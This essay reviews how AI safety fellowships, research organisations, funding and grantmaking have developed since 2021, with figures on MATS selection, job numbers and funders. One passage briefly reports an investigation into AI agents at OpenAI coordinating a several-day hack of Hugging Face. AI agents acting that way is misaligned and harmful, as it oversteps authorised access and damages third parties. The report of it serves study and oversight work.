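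Anthropic runs a fellowship for safety research. More than 80% of its first cohort produced papers, and more than 40% later joined the company full-time. The hiring rate is better evidence of the fellows' ability than any survey, since Anthropic had seen their work before hiring them. But it doesn't show whether they developed that ability during the fellowship or already had it. Anthropic would have reason to run the programme as a long job trial even if the fellows learned nothing.

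### What selection costs

MATS has become harder to get into. Kidd once put the acceptance rate at about 15%. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), yeedrag, who had applied for the winter 2026 cohort, put it at roughly 5% to 8%, and had heard 8% for that round. Pivotal's is around 3%. As with Rethink Priorities' 665 applicants, these rates exaggerate the waste. Kidd gives better evidence of it, saying that many of the people MATS turned down were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety research experience, who couldn't find a better option.

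Yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS and did not get an offer there either. The general form took four hours, questions from particular streams took 13, a coding test took two, and a work test took three.

By a rough calculation, selection takes more of applicants' time than of the programme's. To fill 100 places at an 8% acceptance rate, a programme needs about 1,250 applicants. If staff spend 15 minutes on each, the first review takes about 310 hours. Mentoring the 100 successful applicants for one to two hours a week, as Buck Shlegeris had suggested in 2021, takes 1,200 to 2,400 hours over twelve weeks, so vetting still takes the programme less time than mentoring. But if every applicant spends four hours on the general form, as yeedrag did, together they spend 5,000 hours, at least twice what mentors give to the people who get in. In January 2026 MATS told applicants that it had shortened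 the form and that most people finished in one to two hours. On the same assumptions, this would save applicants at least 2,500 hours.

Selection can waste mentors' time too. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one person's application to the mid-2024 cohort, which had 40 mentors. Twelve of them invited the applicant to interview and five made offers, which was unusual, but the applicant then decided to do something else.

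MATS now screens people centrally before mentors review them. The first stage includes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants who want to run experiments on AI models then take one or two standardised assessments of research judgement and technical skill, and the coding test alone takes three to five hours. Only those who do well can apply to individual streams. This is close to the common interview that Shlegeris had wanted to design, but mentors still often hold interviews or set work tests of their own.

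Fellowship programmes seem to keep much of what they learn about rejected applicants to themselves. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Many sent the same letter to everyone they rejected, including people who had only just missed out. MATS, one of the better ones, sent long, specific comments on a work test to an applicant who had reached the third stage, though language models had written much of the feedback. The author would like programmes to refer near misses to each other, but doubts that they have the time or trust each other's judgement enough.

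yeedrag advised applicants to polish their MATS application answers, because most other fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can largely be pasted in. Programmes are evidently duplicating one another's work by gathering the same information about the same people. Aird put better vetting with shared results 11th on his list, which now looks too low.

Employers use the fellowships to vet candidates. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they knew. Ordinary academic references were of little use because every professor says that their students are brilliant. A mentor who has watched a fellow for three months can give a more useful assessment, so some organisations wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation.

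They disagreed about how long a trial should last. Three months often seemed too short to distinguish someone who can do research independently from someone who works well under close supervision. But some organisations wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. The shorter trial makes sense for an employer who only wants to hire, but it would be a poor way to train people, since fellows at MATS were only getting started after ten weeks.

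### Are mentors still scarce?

MATS is much better evidence than Aird had in 2021 that many senior people will make time for newcomers. More than 100 people have mentored for it, including Shlegeris. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year, applications from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, and the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold. If these rates lasted three years, mentor applications would grow nearly elevenfold and fellow applications nearly sixfold, but the number of working researchers would only about double.

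This suggests the field is no longer short of people willing to mentor, though good mentors may still be rare. MATS turns down many would-be mentors, and alumni in the 2024 survey got the least from mentors who had very little time or little mentoring experience.

The shortage is clearer inside organisations. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 said organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, even where there was money to hire them, so they mostly looked for people who needed hardly any supervision. MATS describes its findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and a training programme has an interest in hearing that employers want better-trained people. The account is still plausible, because a busy researcher can advise two fellows for twelve weeks and then stop, while a junior employee may need supervision for years.

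MATS gets more out of its mentors' time by employing research managers, who meet fellows weekly, help them plan projects and write papers, and listen when things go badly. Little of this work requires a leading expert. Fellows found research managers more helpful during the 2024 extension, when mentors were less involved, than during the main programme. So MATS can hire people to give newcomers the regular attention that Aird could not provide in half-hour calls.

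Fellows also get a lot from each other. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni described their peers as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. This is weak evidence against Shlegeris's preference for contact with senior researchers, because these fellows had passed a demanding selection process and had experienced researchers around them. Beginners in a reading group might get much less from each other.

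Kidd concluded from his growth figures that the main constraints were training programmes and people able to found organisations. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he is a founder and runs a training programme. In 2026 MATS acted on both points by moving to three cohorts a year and opening a track for people who want to start new AI safety organisations or help the field grow.

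## Research organisations, funding and research tools since 2021

Aird thought that training programmes and research organisations needed each other, because a fellowship is worth much more to a newcomer who can find a job afterwards. He ranked organisations first, and most of those he had links with have grown. Rethink Priorities, his employer in 2021, had 16 staff at the end of 2020 and later reported more than 60. It also sponsors the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Aird co-founded. According to IAPS's *2025 Year in Review*, ten people joined it that year. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and expected to grow by another 50% in 2026, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

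GovAI's *Team* page currently lists about 60 people at the research centre, including five research managers and six people who work on hiring and talent. A group of this size can employ specialists for the vetting and training that Aird wanted research organisations to do.

Redwood Research, the new organisation that Buck Shlegeris was helping to run in 2021, is still active. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* features an August 2026 investigation by Redwood's chief scientist and two staff members of the AI evaluator METR. They examined how AI agents at OpenAI had coordinated a several-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

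The main organisation to close was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Aird had been a research scholar. By its own account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. The freeze was already in force when Aird wrote, and more donors or applicants would not have lifted it. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the institute's final report suggests that it might have needed to invest more in university politics and in relations with the faculty. GovAI began as part of the institute but became independent, which put its hiring beyond the faculty's control.

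### More graduates than jobs

LawAI received 638 applications for its seasonal research fellowship in 2024 and 6,089 in 2025, a 9.5-fold increase in a year when its staff grew by 40%. IAPS chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, an acceptance rate of about 0.5%, compared with 1.5% for Rethink Priorities' internship in 2021. Many people presumably applied to both LawAI and IAPS, and the number of capable applicants surely did not rise 9.5-fold.

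The number of people who finish such programmes is more informative. Zurek reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Nobody has a reliable count of AI safety jobs. In a comment on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from earlier estimates that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety. A grantmaker replied that this was probably too low because the earlier estimates had missed academics and undercounted staff at AI companies.

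If the field has 1,400 people and grows by 25% a year, the rate Ryan Kidd of MATS gave for researchers, it adds 350 jobs a year, or one for every six or seven graduates. If the field is three times as large, it adds about one job for every two graduates. Graduates' prospects are somewhat better than these ratios, since people also leave jobs, some fellows already have a job or a degree to return to, and others complete two fellowships and are counted twice. But the number of jobs has very probably not kept pace with the number of graduates. This is compatible with MATS's report that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, because MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes and its graduates probably do better than most.

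Employers nevertheless have trouble filling posts. Zurek found shortages of senior researchers, research managers and heads of operations, though some of the evidence was anecdotal or unpublished. Openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Fellowships mostly select for research skills, so they produce more of the people who already face the most competition. Nearly half the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, but very few programmes taught them. Zurek acknowledged having been involved in AI safety for only four months and relying heavily on MATS and a few other prolific sources.

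Hiring has other constraints besides senior staff. In interviews in late 2025, MATS heard that some large organisations could have taken on more people but couldn't get the positions approved internally. Leading AI companies also tend to choose their own engineers for jobs putting safety research into their products. These jobs require years of experience with large software systems, which a fellowship can't provide.

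GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places GovAI alumni have gone, and says GovAI will adapt its programmes to support careers other than research and policy. The planned change fits Aird's view that some aspiring researchers would do more good in another line of work.

### Aird becomes a funder

Aird's own career is a small example of the pipeline working. After working at Rethink Priorities, he joined a new AI policy centre at RAND, a large American think tank, in the centre's early months. MATS credits him with helping the centre grow to more than 100 people. He became an associate director there and is now AI Program Director at Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants and advises donors. In 2021 he had advised newcomers to test their fit for management and to consider established think tanks outside effective altruism,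 and he later did both.

His move into grantmaking also shows how the field can lose a supervisor just as that person becomes most useful to juniors. The move gives him a stake in his own recommendations as well. MATS names Longview among the donors without whom it could not run its upcoming programmes, and Aird sits on MATS's board. Whatever part he plays in those grants, he now helps to fund and govern the kind of work he ranked near the top of his list.

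### Was money really a minor constraint?

Aird ranked increasing research funding 18th of 19 options, and Shlegeris thought it would be almost useless for longtermist work. Effective altruism lost one of its two largest sources of funding when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

Fourteen months later the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had plenty of money in 2021, was appealing for donations. In *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*, Barnes, Linch and calebp (2024) wrote that many great projects were going "either unfunded or underfunded". This claim was part of a fundraising appeal, but the fund had also changed what it supported. Caleb Parikh, who led it, said that over the previous three months it had moved towards grants its managers felt more confident in, mostly because it was short of money. He also said that people inside the community, or with recognisable credentials,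 often took much less time to assess. A shortage of money is therefore likely to hurt unknown newcomers most, since they are riskier to fund and take longer to assess.

By December 2024 the fund had enough money again. In *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for*, Harris (2024) invited proposals for over $500,000. But the fund had narrowed its scope, and Harris thought that the movement as a whole still had less money than before FTX's collapse. He wrote that many promising projects, in areas from AI safety to animal welfare, were short of funds, and that projects often depended on Open Philanthropy.

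Toon Alfrink, whose 2019 post on vetting Aird had cited, replied that he had left the movement angrily a few years earlier. He wrote that with so few funders and such an unpredictable standard, people had every incentive to stick to popular views, because their careers depended on it. He added that neither more money from the same funder nor more staff to distribute it would solve this.

Benjamin Todd described shortages of both money and grantmakers that month. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, he wrote that organisations often got 80% of their funding from one foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures, had so little spare capacity that it could easily miss new organisations needing less than $250,000, or anyone who needed an answer fast.

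Funding for AI safety has grown greatly since 2021. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the field over $400 million in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. That is about as much as the whole effective altruism movement was giving away per year in 2021. Coefficient plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. The charity 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

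### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

Funders now say they lack staff. Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually stays in an account for another year. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers.

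In 2021 Shlegeris thought he could make a grant in about two hours, but he meant small grants to individuals who already had mentors. Coefficient increasingly looks for a gap in the field, designs an organisation to fill it and recruits a founder, which takes far more staff time per dollar. IAPS's fellowship began partly in this way, when Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested it and offered a grant. IAPS had already considered the idea, but 80,000 Hours reports that it decided to go ahead because of Hazell's advice and the money. Aird counted creating things to fund as part of grantmaking capacity, and that now seems to be the scarcest part.

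The writer Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser that he did not see how this could be the whole explanation. He said he could name five organisations, including MATS, that could each put another $10 million to good use. He had sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave its temporary grantmakers a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this was easy, Coefficient could do it too.

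Muehlhauser offered several explanations. An organisation might want money from other donors so as not to depend on Coefficient, or its extra spending might do some good but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for somebody to review it. Only the last two are about staff. The first is a shortage of other donors, and Coefficient could change the second at any time by lowering its standard. Muehlhauser didn't comment on Alexander's five examples, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the problem more grantmakers would solve.

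Abramovitch made a different argument against the claim. He argued that with about 50 grantmakers for 1,400 workers, each would be responsible for only 28 people, many of them at companies that don't need grants or at organisations that need little more than a renewal. The grantmaker who had questioned his total replied that the people who matter are those who would work in the field if somebody funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and suggested that if money was so plentiful, some grantmakers should do the work themselves. We can learn little from his ratio about how long it takes to start a new organisation, but he was right that talented grantmakers have other valuable things to do. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders are scarce too.

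Coefficient, like the organisations it funds, has trouble taking on junior staff. Muehlhauser said that several of his colleagues had come straight from university and soon directed a great deal of money, but that he could hire only so many such people before he needed more experienced managers. A reader, Jenna Parr, noted that the colleagues he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient often hires fewer people in a round than it planned. One commenter complained that organisations in the field plead for applicants, encourage people who are unsure to apply, and then reject nearly all of them, saying that there were too many applicants.

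Even so, grantmaking teams are growing. Zurek reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Longview advertised for one to three more in *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026). Hazell thought AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. These funders may soon have much more to give away. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

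### Elicit, lists of questions and Effective Thesis

Shlegeris said that if Elicit, the automated research assistant, turned out to be amazing, it should succeed commercially. It has done fairly well so far. The nonprofit Ought developed Elicit and made it a separate company in 2023 with $9 million from investors, as Data Phoenix reported in *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding*. In February 2025, Elicit announced that it had raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, and that more than 400,000 researchers used it each month.

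The job site Simplify reports that Elicit now claims five million users but faces competition from research agents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic bundle with their products. Elicit's valuation reflects what investors hope for and does not show that the company is profitable. But Shlegeris's argument has held up in one respect, since Elicit attracted private investment and did not have to rely on donors. Aird had wanted newcomers to use such a tool, and several are now available.

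Aird gave up on the shared database of research questions, and nothing as successful has come of it. The nearest thing is The Unjournal's *"Research with potential for impact" database*. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in public, and it suggests that students might use the database to explore topics. But the database lists existing papers, so students still have to work out their own research questions.

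*What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) revives part of Aird's idea in a more promising form. Applicants currently have to work out what the field needs, design a project and propose themselves to run it, and grantmakers have to judge all three at once. The post proposes that specialists do the first two jobs, so that grantmakers only have to decide whether a particular person can carry out the plan. Unlike Aird's directory, the resulting list of projects would come with a funder who wanted the work done.

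Effective Thesis, which Aird ranked fourth, is still running but has stayed small. In 2022 it needed $300,000 to $1.37 million for the following year, depending on how fast it grew, according to Effective Thesis' *Activities and Impact Evaluation [June 2021-June 2022]*. That would have been a small sum for the movement's largest donors. Effective Thesis' *Our Mission* lists a team of three and reports that the organisation has supported over 2,000 students since 2017 and coached more than 500 of them individually. It now also runs an eight-week course in which students compare thesis topics in small groups, which takes less expert time than individual coaching. These figures don't measure how many students chose a better topic as a result.

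### AI systems as junior researchers

Elicit began with literature reviews, which the research assistant in Aird's 2021 notes had done in return for close supervision. AI systems now do much more. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to let AI agents build entire software features on their own.

Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did. They could see when the AI had designed a program badly and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good research directions and direct AI systems. In late 2025, the organisations still strongly preferred researchers who could run experiments quickly on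 an existing agenda.

These were employers' expectations, and MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the findings of its similar 2024 study had held up. Somebody who joins MATS in January 2027 and wins a place on the extension will finish between autumn 2027 and spring 2028, about when employers expected demand for juniors to start falling. Muehlhauser reported in May 2026 that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to take over all AI research and development even sooner, within a year or two.

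It is also getting harder to know what to train people for. Zurek thought new programmes in AI security would probably be valuable, but was unsure because Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. AI has been less help with choosing whom to train. People who run fellowships told Zurek they were very sceptical of letting language models review applications, except to reject obvious mismatches.

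If AI can do a junior's first tasks, a newcomer has less to offer a busy researcher in exchange for supervision. Each organisation can then save time by hiring only people who already have good judgement, but somebody still has to train those people first. MATS wants programmes to develop researchers who can work with increasing independence and eventually mentor others. An employer that does this spends time supervising researchers and may lose them to another organisation once they no longer need supervision.
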